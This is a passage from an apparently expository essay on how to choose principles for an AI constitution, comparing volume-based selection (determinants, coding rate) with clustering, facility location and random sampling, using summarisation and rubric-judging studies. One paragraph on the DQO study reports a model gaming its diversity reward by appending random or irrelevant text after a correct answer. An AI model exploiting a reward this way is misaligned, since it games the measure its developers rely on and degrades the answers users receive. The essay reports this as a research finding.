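2. An embedding model turns the principles into vectors, and k-means sorts them into clusters.
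3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each cluster and discards the others.
4. A language model applies each surviving principle to every pair and votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The algorithm removes principles that don't help to predict people's choices, along with those relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

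Clustering saves money and removes repetition, but most of the selection happens in the last two steps, testing and filtering. When Findeis and colleagues left out those steps, the constitutions got worse on all four of their datasets. Keeping duplicates made the constitutions worse on two datasets and better on the other two. The researchers suggest that repetition may help when a principle goes against what the judge model would otherwise choose.

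Picking at random is risky because a cluster can contain poor principles. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the procedure and got "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. Later steps can remove a principle like that, but they can't recover a better one it displaced from the same cluster. Henneking and Beger therefore choose the principle closest to the centre of the cluster. They also changed the prompt in the first step to ask for more general principles.

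With both changes, the constitution correctly predicted 94% of choices on artificial data, up from 92%, and 73.8% on a filtered set of real comparisons, up from 71.2%. On unfiltered data, accuracy hardly changed, going from 60.65% to 60.55%. The gains are small given test sets of 50 and 500 pairs, and we can't tell how much the choice of representative contributed to them.

The principle nearest a cluster's centre is likely to be typical and readable, but it may be bland. In a cluster about privacy, "protect personal data" would probably be chosen over "protect children's personal data". Clusters also inherit any faults of the embedding. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a thesis by Kostolansky (2024), clustered the comparisons themselves and found that they grouped by topic, not by what people preferred.

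### Why outliers attract volume selection

The hot-sauce principle is a bigger problem for volume selection than for k-means. K-means with a random pick selects it only if it happens to be drawn from its cluster or has a cluster to itself. Volume selection favors it because it is unlike all the others.

Principles for AI systems have a lot in common. They are about one subject and often begin with the same few words, so even unrelated ones may have fairly high cosines. Suppose a list contains m principles, every two of which have a cosine of r, and a new sentence has a cosine of a with each of them. Its squared height above their span is then

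d² = 1 − m a² / (1 + (m − 1) r)

With ten principles on the list and r = 0.5, adding another genuine principle that has a cosine of 0.5 with each would multiply the squared volume by 0.55. Adding an off-topic sentence that has a cosine of 0.1 with each, such as a complaint about the survey's payment, would multiply it by 0.98.

If the pool has 970 such principles and 30 off-topic sentences, and each off-topic sentence has a cosine of 0.1 to everything else, the list of 30 with the greatest volume contains at least 29 of the off-topic sentences. Real pools won't be this uniform, but the calculation shows how a pool that is 97% sound can produce a useless list. A garbled sentence could get onto the list in the same way if its embedding is far from that of the principle its author meant.

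Tests on other kinds of data show a milder version of the same effect. *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (Iyer, 2026) used artificial datasets with large clusters, small clusters and isolated outliers. Outliers made up 36% of the points chosen by log-determinant and 24% of those chosen by facility location. The log-determinant also covered the data as a whole less well, with an average distance from a point to the nearest chosen one of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for facility location. This is direct evidence against the premise that the most spread-out set covers a pool best.

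*DecomposeRL* (2026) used real sentences to test farthest-point selection, which is related to volume selection and also rewards distance. The researchers used three methods to choose 5,000 of 17,328 factual claims, and divided a two-dimensional map of the embeddings into small squares. For each method, they counted the occupied squares that contained a chosen claim and the chosen claims that were among the 5% most isolated in the pool.

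| Method | Occupied squares covered | Chosen claims that were outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 66.6% | 7.6% |
| K-means, nearest to centre | 68.3% | 7.0% |
| Farthest-point | 56.6% | 12.5% |

A random choice would pick outliers 5% of the time, so all three methods over-select them to some extent. The damage is limited when there are thousands of places to fill, but an outlier does more harm in a constitution with perhaps 30.

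Facility location can also favor outliers, because a chosen sentence gets full credit for being similar to itself. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) shows that in a simple model of noisy training data, this credit makes the method select the noisiest examples. Counting only a sentence's similarity to other sentences on the list fixes the problem. In the merged pool of three sentences, the scores for the pairs AB, AC and BC change from 2, 2.6 and 2.6 to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6. AB now scores highest because C represents only itself and no longer gets credit for that.

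Developers can also remove outliers before they select. *Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026) studies a method that maximises the smallest distance between any two chosen points, and describes it as particularly vulnerable to noise. To address this, it ignores a fixed number of points, those farthest from their nearest neighbours. *A Multi-criteria Approach for Fast and Outlier-aware Representative Selection from Manifolds* (Sedghi, Atia and Georgiopoulos, 2020) measures how much each point helps to reconstruct the others, and rejects those that mostly reconstruct themselves. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) keeps the outliers in the pool but adds a facility-location term to a diversity score to make them less likely to be chosen.

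### The case for the lone view

All these remedies would remove C without anyone reading it. C could be a demand for more hashtags or it could be "never help anyone make a biological weapon", and the embeddings might look the same in both cases. Most people would want the weapons rule in a constitution even if only one in a hundred thought to write it down.

This is the best argument for volume selection, and frequency-based methods are open to the objection. A principle about suicidal users would probably apply to far fewer than 10% of ordinary conversations, so the default filter in Inverse Constitutional AI would delete it. Bell and colleagues warn that preference data underemphasise rare but critical safety concerns for this reason. The same trade-off appears in selecting training data. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) notes that methods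 which keep only typical examples overlook sound and informative ones that are less typical.

Iyer's experiment partly supports the argument. Log-determinant chose members of the small clusters at 1.89 times their share of the data, while facility location chose them at 0.95 times, so log-determinant found real minorities as well as junk. Volume selection is also hard to manipulate by repetition. An organised group that submits one sentence 500 times gains nothing from the copies, whereas under facility location the copies might well get the sentence selected.

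However, volume selection favours C because few other sentences resemble it, not because it is serious. If the pool has many principles about dangerous requests, the one about biological weapons may be close to them, and a principle about hashtags may be selected instead. *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (2018) gives the example of search results, where a DPP prefers a set covering several aspects of a query to one about the most popular aspect. This preference is sensible when every result is relevant, which a search engine has usually checked, but a raw pool of principles has had no such check.

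Iyer proposes a way to tell a small group from an isolated point. For a score f, a pool V and a list S, he maximises

f(S) + f(V without S) − f(V)

This measures what the list and the remaining sentences have in common. A member of a small cluster scores well because similar sentences remain in the pool, while a sentence orthogonal to all the others adds nothing. In the same experiment, applying this to the log-determinant cut the share of outliers from 36% to 14% and doubled the presence of small clusters, from 1.89 to 3.79 times their share. It would be a useful check for a pool of principles, but it only counts a concern if at least two people raise it in similar words, so C would still score nothing, however serious it was.

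### Weighting principles by support

A developer can keep volume selection and add information about people through the quality term of a DPP. If quality is the share of people who support a principle, the three qualities are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and the scores become:

- A and B: 0.6² × 0.39² × 0.64 ≈ 0.035
- A and C: 0.6² × 0.01² × 1 ≈ 0.00004
- B and C: 0.39² × 0.01² × 1 ≈ 0.00002

A and B now win by a factor of almost 1,000, and the method distinguishes A from B. It may even give popularity too much weight. C would need 32 supporters to replace B, compared with 16 under facility location. Using the square root of each share as the quality would lower that number to 25.

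The definition of support matters even more, because the number of people who wrote a principle can differ greatly from the number who agree with it once they see it. If 70 of the 100 people endorse C after reading it, and support for A and B is unchanged, the pair A and C scores about 0.18 and easily beats the pair A and B. A vote can therefore select the warning about biological weapons and still reject the hashtags, which no measure of distance can do reliably.

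The text of the principles doesn't show how many people support each one. Counting near-duplicates gives a rough estimate if each sentence comes from a different person and nobody has merged the duplicates. If a language model wrote the principles, the count shows only how often the model repeated itself, so the developer would have to ask people what they think of the candidate principles.

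## Evidence from summarisation and data selection

News summaries can be checked against something close to a correct answer, which constitutions don't have. In extractive summarisation, a program copies a few sentences from a collection of articles, and researchers compare them with summaries that people wrote of the same articles. The human summaries reflect what readers thought important, so researchers can use them to test whether a varied selection also covers what matters.

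### Two summarisers

Much of this work used collections from the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation contests in the 2000s. Each collection had about ten news articles on one event, and a summary could be at most 665 bytes, or roughly 100 words. The usual score, ROUGE-1, measures how many single words a summary shares with human-written summaries, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score mostly ignores sentence order, and repetition wastes a summary's limited space.

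Kulesza and Taskar used a DPP with a quality term. They measured the similarity between two sentences as the cosine between their word-count vectors, with rare words given more weight. Quality depended on 39 features, such as a sentence's length, its position in the article and its resemblance to the rest of the collection. They learned the weights of these features from 30 collections. For each collection, a greedy procedure picked sentences that closely matched the human summaries, and training then set the weights to make those selections as probable as possible under the DPP. They tested the model on 50 other collections.

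On the same 50 collections, Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, tested coverage and diversity separately. They used submodular scores without determinants. Their coverage score for a summary S of a collection V is

coverage(S) = sum over all i in V of min(sum of s_ij over j in S, α × sum of s_ij over j in V)

Each sentence in the collection adds its total similarity to the summary to the summary's score, capped at a fraction α of its total similarity to the whole collection. Once a sentence reaches its cap, adding similar sentences to the summary doesn't increase its contribution.

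To score a summary's diversity, they sorted the sentences into clusters of about five, added up the importance of the chosen sentences in each cluster, and summed the square roots of these totals. Suppose a summary contains one sentence, of importance 4. Adding a sentence of importance 9 from the same cluster brings the score to √13, or about 3.6, while adding one of importance 4 from a new cluster brings it to 2 + 2 = 4. The less important sentence raises the score more because it comes from a new cluster.

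| Study | Method | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and Taskar | Opening lines of the collection | 32.08 |
| | Learned quality with a simple penalty for similarity | 36.01 |
| | The same quality scores in a DPP | 37.48 |
| | DPP with quality weights learned inside it, greedy search | 38.20 |
| Lin and Bilmes | Total similarity without a cap | 32.44 |
| | Diversity score alone | 37.81 |
| | Capped coverage alone | 38.65 |
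| | Capped coverage and diversity | 38.90 |

### How much of the gain came from diversity

The full DPP system scored 6.1 points more than the opening lines. Using a determinant instead of the simple penalty, which subtracts a sentence's similarity to the nearest one already chosen, added 1.5 points. Learning the quality weights inside the DPP, instead of judging each sentence separately, added another 0.7. The remaining 3.9 points came from the quality scores and the simple penalty together, and no run separates the two. Kulesza and Taskar didn't report a DPP that gave every sentence equal quality, so their experiment doesn't show how well volume selection works by itself.

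Lin and Bilmes's diversity score doesn't test pure diversity either, because it defines a sentence's importance as its average similarity to the collection. An unusual sentence in its own cluster therefore adds little to the score. The largest gain in their experiment, 6.2 points, came from capping coverage, and adding the diversity score to capped coverage raised the result by just 0.25. The cap reduces repetition, but it does so by tracking how well the summary covers each sentence in the collection, whereas volume selection depends only on the chosen sentences.

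Comparisons between the two papers are less reliable. Kulesza and Taskar rebuilt an earlier system by Lin and Bilmes and got 37.39, while Lin and Bilmes report 38.39 for it, probably because the two teams prepared the text differently. That one-point gap is larger than several of the differences in the table.

The summarisation results support using diversity to correct a measure of importance, but not using volume alone. The learned weights can't be applied to principles, since a principle has no position in a news article. Lin and Bilmes's coverage score is easier to apply. It needs similarities and a value for α, and Lin and Bilmes chose α using human summaries from the previous year.

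### Selecting key points for a language model

Language models, which write summaries in their own words, have since replaced these systems, but they can neglect parts of a long input. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method to counter this. A model breaks each article into short, self-contained key points, a DPP uses embeddings to select a varied set of them, and the model rewrites that set as a summary.

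They tested this on 245 news stories with ten articles each. Each story came with questions that its articles answered differently, and a summary's score was the share of those questions that a reader could answer correctly from it. GPT-4o marked the summaries. In a sample of its verdicts, human annotators agreed with it 86% of the time on whether a summary answered the question and 95% of the time on whether the answer was right.

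| Input to the final summary | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 33.2% | 55.2% | 47.8% | 24.3% |
| All key points | 34.7% | 54.4% | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Key points that GPT-4o selected | 43.7% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Key points that the DPP selected | 47.1% | 58.1% | 59.2% | 36.5% |

The DPP did best with all four models, beating the next-best method by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. But on a larger set of questions that GPT-4o wrote about the individual articles, the DPP and GPT-4o's selection tied when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may make better use of long inputs.

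This is encouraging for selecting principles because key points, like principles, are short sentences that make sense out of context. But the experiment has no random baseline, so part of the gain may come from giving the model a shorter list, regardless of which key points are on it. Every key point also came from an article about the story in question, so a DPP had little chance to pick something like the hot-sauce principle.

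Padmakumar and colleagues also measured the effect of selecting for quality as well as diversity. They gave each story several imagined readers with different interests, and counted only the questions relevant to each reader. Weighting the key points by relevance raised the DPP's score by 1.8 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. With GPT-3.5, the unweighted DPP did slightly worse than GPT-4o's selection, but adding the weights put it ahead.

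### Rewarding varied answers

Determinants can also shape what a model writes in the first place. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Large Language Models via Determinantal Point Processes*, were trying to fix a side effect of training, which tends to make a model give nearly the same answer every time. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), has the model write k answers to each prompt, usually four, and embeds them. It then trains the model to increase

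(sum of the answers' rewards) + α × log det(L + I)

Here L is the matrix of cosines between the answers, the rewards come from a separate model that scores quality, and α sets the weight of diversity. Adding I keeps the second term from falling without limit when two answers are almost identical.

The researchers compared DQO with training on the reward alone and with training that adds an entropy bonus, which encourages less predictable wording. They used small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Scores for general instructions come from the reward model, and scores for school mathematics are percentages.

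| Training | Instructions, one answer | Instructions, best of ten | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 5.65 | 8.39 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| Entropy bonus | 4.71 | 7.70 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

DQO improved the best of ten answers on both tasks, with almost no loss in the quality of a single answer. The entropy bonus did slightly better on the mathematics task but clearly worse on the instruction task.

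In another test, the researchers asked models to recommend a city, 100 times each. The model trained on reward alone named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. Rewarding the average distance between answers produced four cities, and rewarding the determinant produced eleven. This fits the theory, because a few tight clusters that are far apart can have a high average distance but almost no volume. However, rewarding the determinant also cut Tokyo from 97 recommendations to one, which is a problem for anyone who wants a representative list. That change may be welcome in travel advice, but a constitution that lost its most popular principle this way would be hard to defend.

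The method also failed in two ways. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the model learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its answers look more diverse. This is the outlier problem again, but here the model produced the outliers itself. The second failure came from reducing the weight of I, which brings the score closer to the plain determinant. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 did no harm, but at 0.1, the share of distinct four-word phrases on instructions rose from 69% to 96% while the average quality of a single answer fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

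Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues defend the determinant with a small simulation. They took 90 vectors, of which 40 lay near one axis, 40 near a second and ten near a third. Choosing uniformly among them gives the third direction a ninth of the weight, while maximising the log-determinant gives each direction about a third. Someone who cares only about the third direction gets three times as much of it, and someone who cares only about the first gets a quarter less. If the vectors stood for 90 people who each cared about their own direction, the average person would be worse off, with about 0.33 instead of 0.41, but the worst-off would gain. Maximising the determinant is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which concerns matter and wants to avoid the worst case, but it is harder to justify if the developer knows how many people hold each concern.

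### Comparison with random choice

When researchers select training data, diversity methods don't always beat random sampling. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) used a fixed-size determinantal point process (DPP) over embeddings to select a varied reference set of examples, and found no large improvement over choosing uniformly at random. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* that diversity methods sometimes did worse than random selection in earlier studies.

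Random samples do well partly because they resemble the full dataset. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, trained two language models on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets. They sorted each dataset into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full data. Random subsets matched the full data best in every case, and accuracy tended to be lower the more a method's subsets differed from the full data, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They then tried taking one example from each of many clusters, which mostly tied with random selection but did better than every other method on small subsets of a much more mixed collection.

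The study didn't test determinants, and it counts a subset as good coverage if it keeps the pool's proportions, which volume selection deliberately changes.

Yang and colleagues compared several methods more directly by building 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each, training a model on each set, and checking whether 11 measures of diversity predicted the results. Distance-based measures, in which they include the log-determinant, tended to underrate the well-performing sets selected by facility location and k-means and to overrate sets from farthest-point selection. But farthest-point selection gave the best results when they repeated the experiment with a different model, so the findings don't count against spread in general.

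They attribute this to distance meaning different things in different parts of the space. Two mathematics problems can have similar embeddings and still teach different things. The researchers therefore proposed a measure that stretches distances in crowded regions and gives more weight to near neighbours, and its correlation with performance was about 0.97. Similarly, a pool of principles might contain dozens of sentences about privacy whose small differences matter a great deal to the people who wrote them.

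A log-determinant may also be an unreliable measure of difference in meaning on real text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) made multiple series of five datasets, each dataset with 10,000 sentences from 50 Wikipedia topics. The topics came from 10 broad domains in the first dataset and from 50 in the last, so the later datasets should count as more diverse. The log-determinant ranked the datasets perfectly on simulated vectors with the same structure, but on the real sentences its average rank correlation with the correct order was only 0.24.

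About 18% of the sentences weren't really about their topic, which may explain part of the drop. Other measures did better on the same kind of text. The best overall, which builds a graph of the embeddings, had an average correlation of 0.88 across three kinds of diversity. A constitution is far shorter than 10,000 sentences, so the 0.24 figure doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to test the score on real principles before relying on it.

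### What is different about principles

Random selection works well for training data but probably won't for a short list of principles. A random sample of 10,000 examples will almost certainly include any theme that makes up 1% of a large pool. If a developer draws 30 principles at random from 1,000, a theme with ten principles has a 74% chance of being left out, and even one with 100 principles has a 4% chance. Some deliberate spreading of the selection is therefore more useful here than for training data.

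Principles are also much shorter than news sentences, which averaged about 23 words in the summarisation tests. Comparing word counts works well for news because articles on one event repeat the same names and places. But "be honest" and "tell the truth" share no words, so Kulesza and Taskar's similarity measure would score them the same as any two sentences with no words in common. Comparing principles therefore requires embeddings, and the results depend on how well the embedding model represents a sentence of two or three words.

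Summaries and constitutions also differ in how they can handle opposed items. A news summary can report that one side wants a law and the other doesn't, and it scores better on the questions in Padmakumar and colleagues' test if it includes both. But a constitution that tells a model both to do something and not to do it is contradictory. Someone has to settle the disagreement or write a principle that both sides can accept, because selection does neither.

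The biggest difference is that value principles have no agreed reference list. Even for news, people summarising the same articles choose different words. In the 2003 collections, the human summaries scored only 56 on ROUGE-1, although each was compared with a set that included itself. People would probably disagree more about a constitution. A developer could still build a rough reference by asking a few dozen people to choose 30 principles each from the pool, then check how many of their choices have a counterpart on the list of greatest volume. The participants would first have to read all 1,000 candidates.

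## A test on rubrics for judging AI answers

Records of which answers people preferred can partly replace the missing reference list for principles that judge AI answers. If a list of principles helps a judge model pick the answers that people picked, it captures something about what they wanted. *Auto-Rubric*, published in October 2025 by Xie and colleagues at Alibaba and Ant Group and later revised, applied this test to criteria selected by coding rate, the log-determinant score borrowed from data compression. It is the closest thing so far to a direct test of volume selection on principles.

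### From preferences to five headings

The procedure works like this:

1. A language model reads a prompt and two answers, sees which answer the annotator preferred, and writes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. A judge model applies the criteria to the same two answers. If it picks the wrong one, the language model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
3. After every batch of ten pairs, the new criteria join those already on the list. A greedy algorithm then selects a new list from this combined pool, each time adding the criterion that raises the coding rate most.
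4. The process ends when further batches add too little to the coding rate.
5. A language model rewrites the selected criteria as five headings with a few specific checks under each.

The main experiment used HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset with 4,626 training pairs. With the permitted error ε set to 0.5, the process stopped after seven batches, or 70 pairs, and left about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues made a second list from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers.

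The checks in step 2 improved the criteria. On HelpSteer3, the first drafts picked the preferred answer in their own pair 86.1% of the time, and the revised ones did so 95.8% of the time. But a criterion can pass these checks simply by describing the better answer. The 2025 list includes one criterion that a horror scene mentions a creature's "rhombus tail", and another that a character from the children's cartoon KikoRiki remains a prankster. Xie and colleagues argue that such details help the judge to reason by analogy, though the criteria in the revised version are more general. A score that rewards distance would tend to keep such specific criteria, just as it would tend to keep the hot-sauce principle.

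The judge receives only the five headings and their checks, not the selected list. A language model did much of the shortening. The guide to OpenJudge, a software package that includes the method, gives one criterion per pair as the default. If the study used that setting, 70 pairs produced about 70 candidates, and selection by coding rate removed only about ten of them.

The rewriting step also favours general principles. In the 2025 version, its prompt requires every heading to be necessary for all queries, so a rule about suicidal users could be kept only as one of at most 25 checks, however far its embedding was from those of other rules.

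### Comparisons with random choice and clustering

Xie and colleagues tested the lists on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts and answers labeled to show which answer is better. The judge here is Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, and each score is the percentage of its choices that match the labels.

| Criteria given to the judge | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
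| None | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Selected at random | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Selected by coding rate | 82.27 | 88.11 |

Selecting criteria by coding rate beat selecting them at random by 3.16 points on RewardBench2 and 1.31 on RM-Bench, which is evidence that spreading out the criteria helps a judge. However, random selection achieved about half of the total improvement on each benchmark, so much of the benefit comes from having any list of checked criteria. Removing the revisions in step 2 lowered the scores by 2.43 and 2.04 points, and replacing the headings with a flat list lowered them by 1.13 and 0.70.

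Random selection is also a weak baseline. Any method that removes near-duplicates might beat it, and the experiment didn't include clustering, facility location or a ranking of criteria by their accuracy. Xie and colleagues rejected k-means because it makes each cluster compact and doesn't aim for diversity across the whole list. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't show that k-means would produce a worse list. They also report only one score for random selection, with no range across repeated draws, so chance may account for part of the gap.

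The comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI comes closest to a test against clustering. That method groups principles with k-means and then tests them on preference data. The table gives the average score over four benchmarks: the two above, plus the original RewardBench and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Inverse Constitutional AI | Coding rate, HelpSteer3 list | Coding rate, UltraFeedback list |
|---|---|---|---|
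| Qwen3-8B | 84.45 | 84.60 | 84.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.55 | 84.57 | 85.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.54 | 86.26 | 85.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.15 | 89.30 | 89.10 |
| GPT-4o | 76.21 | 79.30 | 77.88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.75 | 88.85 | 88.04 |

The HelpSteer3 list did better with five of the six judges, by about one point on average across all six. The UltraFeedback list was very slightly behind Inverse Constitutional AI with three judges and ahead with the other three. Nearly all of the 2.72-point lead with Qwen3-32B came from JudgeBench, where it scored 80.86 to 70.85. The averages on the other three benchmarks were 88.06 to 87.77, though Inverse Constitutional AI was ahead on RewardBench2.

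It is hard to say how much of the remaining advantage comes from the coding rate, because the two procedures also differ in how they write and check criteria, and only one arranges them under headings. The choice of model to write the criteria can matter more than any of these differences. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o scored 79.02 on RewardBench2 with criteria written by Qwen3-32B, but 74.53 with criteria it wrote itself.

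### Why the coding rate levels off

The coding rate rose a lot in the first few batches and very little by the seventh, and the process stopped early. Xie and colleagues take this as confirmation that a tiny fraction of the data is enough to capture the core criteria behind people's preferences. They describe alignment signals, the information about what people want, as "highly compressible". If that were right, a short constitution could cover most of what people care about.

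But the formula makes the score level off even if every new criterion is about something completely different. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that the logarithms are natural. With ε = 0.5, ε² is 0.25, and the coding rate of n criteria is

½ log det(I + (4/n) EᵀE)

Each entry on the diagonal of this matrix is 1 + 4/n. For a given diagonal, the determinant is largest when all the other entries are zero, just as a box with edges of fixed length has the greatest volume when the edges are perpendicular. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries, so the highest possible coding rate is

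½ log (1 + 4/n)ⁿ = (n/2) log(1 + 4/n)

This comes to 0.80 for one criterion, 1.68 for ten and 1.94 for sixty. Since log(1 + x) is less than x for positive x, the score is always less than (n/2)(4/n) = 2. This limit doesn't depend on n, so it is the same for a pool of a hundred unrelated human values as for a pool of a million.

The next table shows what would happen if each batch added ten criteria at right angles to one another and to all the earlier ones.

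| Criteria on the list | Coding rate | Gain from the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.682 | 1.682 |
| 20 | 1.823 | 0.141 |
| 30 | 1.877 | 0.054 |
| 40 | 1.906 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 1.924 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 1.936 | 0.012 |
| 70 | 1.945 | 0.009 |

The gains fall steeply although nothing repeats, so a curve that flattens after a few batches isn't evidence that people's preferences are few.

The ceiling comes from the division by n, which also makes a duplicate lower the score. Two criteria at right angles have a coding rate of log 3, or 1.099. If the list gains an exact copy of one of them, n becomes 3 and the rate becomes

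½ log[(1 + 8/3)(1 + 4/3)] = 1.073

The copy has a gain of −0.025. A third criterion at right angles to both would instead have raised the rate to 1.271. The coding rate therefore distinguishes new ideas from repeats, but the gain from a new idea shrinks as the list gets longer.

The original formula of Yu and colleagues has an extra factor for the number of embedding dimensions, which gives it a much higher ceiling. With 1,000 dimensions and the same ε, sixty unrelated criteria would score 126.4, and one more would add 1.6. Without the factor, the permitted error is in effect about 16 for vectors of length 1, so the result is hard to interpret as a measure of information.

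### What the stopping point shows

The process may still have stopped because the criteria overlapped. That depends on the length of the embeddings and how the stopping threshold was used.

The appendix doesn't specify whether the embeddings had length 1. Yu and colleagues require some normalisation of this kind, because longer vectors raise the coding rate. If every embedding had length 2, the ceiling would be 8 instead of 2, and the score would level off later.

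The appendix says that selection ends when the gain stays below a threshold of 0.002 for two iterations in a row. The documentation on ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models and code, lists both numbers as the software's defaults. But the paper uses the threshold both in the greedy algorithm, which adds one criterion at a time, and in the loop over batches.

If the threshold applies to each criterion and the embeddings have length 1, even in a pool of unrelated criteria the 42nd would add just over 0.002 and the 43rd would add just under 0.002. Selection would end soon afterwards, regardless of what people cared about. Since the study kept about 60 criteria, either its embeddings were longer or the algorithm didn't apply the threshold this way.

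A fixed threshold per criterion would also be much more lenient at the start. If the pool contained only "be honest", "tell the truth" and "protect personal data", with the cosines assumed earlier, the second honesty sentence would join last and add 0.019, nearly ten times the threshold. The algorithm would keep it but reject a completely new idea that came 43rd or later.

If the threshold applies to each batch, the early stop is more informative. Each batch of ten unrelated criteria would add more than 0.002 until the list had well over a hundred criteria, so a stop after seven batches would mean that the later criteria overlapped with the earlier ones.

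That overlap could still come from the criteria's shared subject and style rather than from what they require. If the cosine between any two criteria were 0.7, the gain from adding ten more would fall to 0.0019 as the list grew from 60 to 70, close to where the process stopped. To show that preferences are few, one would have to keep drawing new pairs and check whether their criteria included requirements missing from the list.

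Another way to test for saturation is to check whether longer lists make a judge more accurate. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a separate study of judging images, accuracy rose from 69.8% with one criterion to 70.2% with five and 74.4% with twenty. This suggests that a list of five single principles would be too short. It doesn't contradict the results of Xie and colleagues, because their five HelpSteer3 headings contained twenty checks in total in the 2025 version.

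### Why accuracy says little about people's values

In Xie and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench2 with a list drawn from 70 pairs. A specialised reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 78.20% after training on 26 million pairs, about 370,000 times as many. But Qwen3-8B already scored about 74% without any list, because it had learned a great deal about good answers in training. The 70 pairs helped it use that knowledge, so the method can work even if they don't contain everything that people value.

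A list can leave out a major area of concern and still get a high score if the judge model already accounts for that area. The HelpSteer3 list has headings for factual accuracy, following instructions, clarity, completeness and consistency in stories, but none for ethics or harm. It still raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench2 from 77.13% to 87.47%. The UltraFeedback list includes ethical responsibility, yet its average score with the same judge was about a point lower than HelpSteer3's. Such an omission is a serious problem for a constitution, because readers would see no commitment about harm and a different judge might not account for it.

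*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of missing criteria more directly. Most prompts in the dataset had at least seven criteria. Liu and colleagues deleted one to three of them at random and retrained a reward model on the rest. Accuracy was 95.65% before the deletions and never changed by more than 0.42 points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. That may be true, but the result also means that a developer who accidentally lost a few criteria would probably not notice from the accuracy.

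Removing a heading that applies to nearly all comparisons does lower accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.1 points when they removed any one of their headings. Each heading produced a verdict on at least 72% of the test comparisons, and the one about clarity did so on 98%. But a principle that affects the verdict in only 0.5% of comparisons can't change accuracy by more than 0.5 points, even if those comparisons are about suicide or weapons.

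A high score also doesn't show that a list came from people's values, because the UltraFeedback list, which came from GPT-4's scores, did almost as well as the one from human choices. Many of the benchmark questions, such as those about mathematics and code, have a right answer regardless of anyone's values. And when people disagree, a single label can record only one side. If 70% of people prefer one answer and the label follows the majority, a list that ignores the other 30% gets a perfect score. The OpenJudge guide advises developers to avoid examples with debatable or contradictory labels. That is sensible for building a reliable grader, but it removes the cases in which people's values differ.

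*PReMISE* (2026) argues that accuracy is "silent on *how* a rubric earns it" and proposes extra measures. One is the share of prompts to which each criterion applies. Another is how much that share falls on a different dataset, which shows whether a criterion is specific to its source. A third is the number of distinct qualities the list of criteria measures. These measures show more clearly than accuracy which cases and ideas a list covers, but none involves asking people whether the list includes their concerns.

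Researchers can also measure coverage of ideas without using accuracy if experts have already listed the ideas. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, did this for due diligence, the checks lawyers carry out before a company buys another or signs a large contract. For each of four tasks, language models read the documents and wrote a large pool of criteria for judging a report on them. Experienced professionals had separately written 58 to 73 criteria per task, and another run of the same language model decided which of these were in the pool.

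On average, the pool included 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but when an embedding score selected 60 criteria per task, the selection included only 34.9%. A greedy selection with access to the experts' list reached the full 87.6% while also choosing 60 criteria, so the loss came from the embedding-based selection rather than the pool.

The embedding score did nearly the opposite of volume selection, so this result isn't evidence against volume selection. The score ranked each criterion by its average cosine similarity to its five nearest neighbours, which favoured ideas that appeared many times. As Karkehabadi and colleagues point out, such a score can pick overlapping criteria and miss a rare but important one. Selecting 60 criteria by volume from the same pools would test whether diversity gives coverage of ideas much better than another accuracy benchmark would. The list would have fewer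 repeats, but criteria that the experts considered irrelevant might take their place.

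## Opposed principles in similar words

Volume selection can pick out different ideas only if the distance between two embeddings reflects what the sentences ask for. The hardest case for that premise is a pair of principles that contradict each other in nearly the same words:

- G: "give your own opinion on moral questions"
- N: "do not give your own opinion on moral questions"

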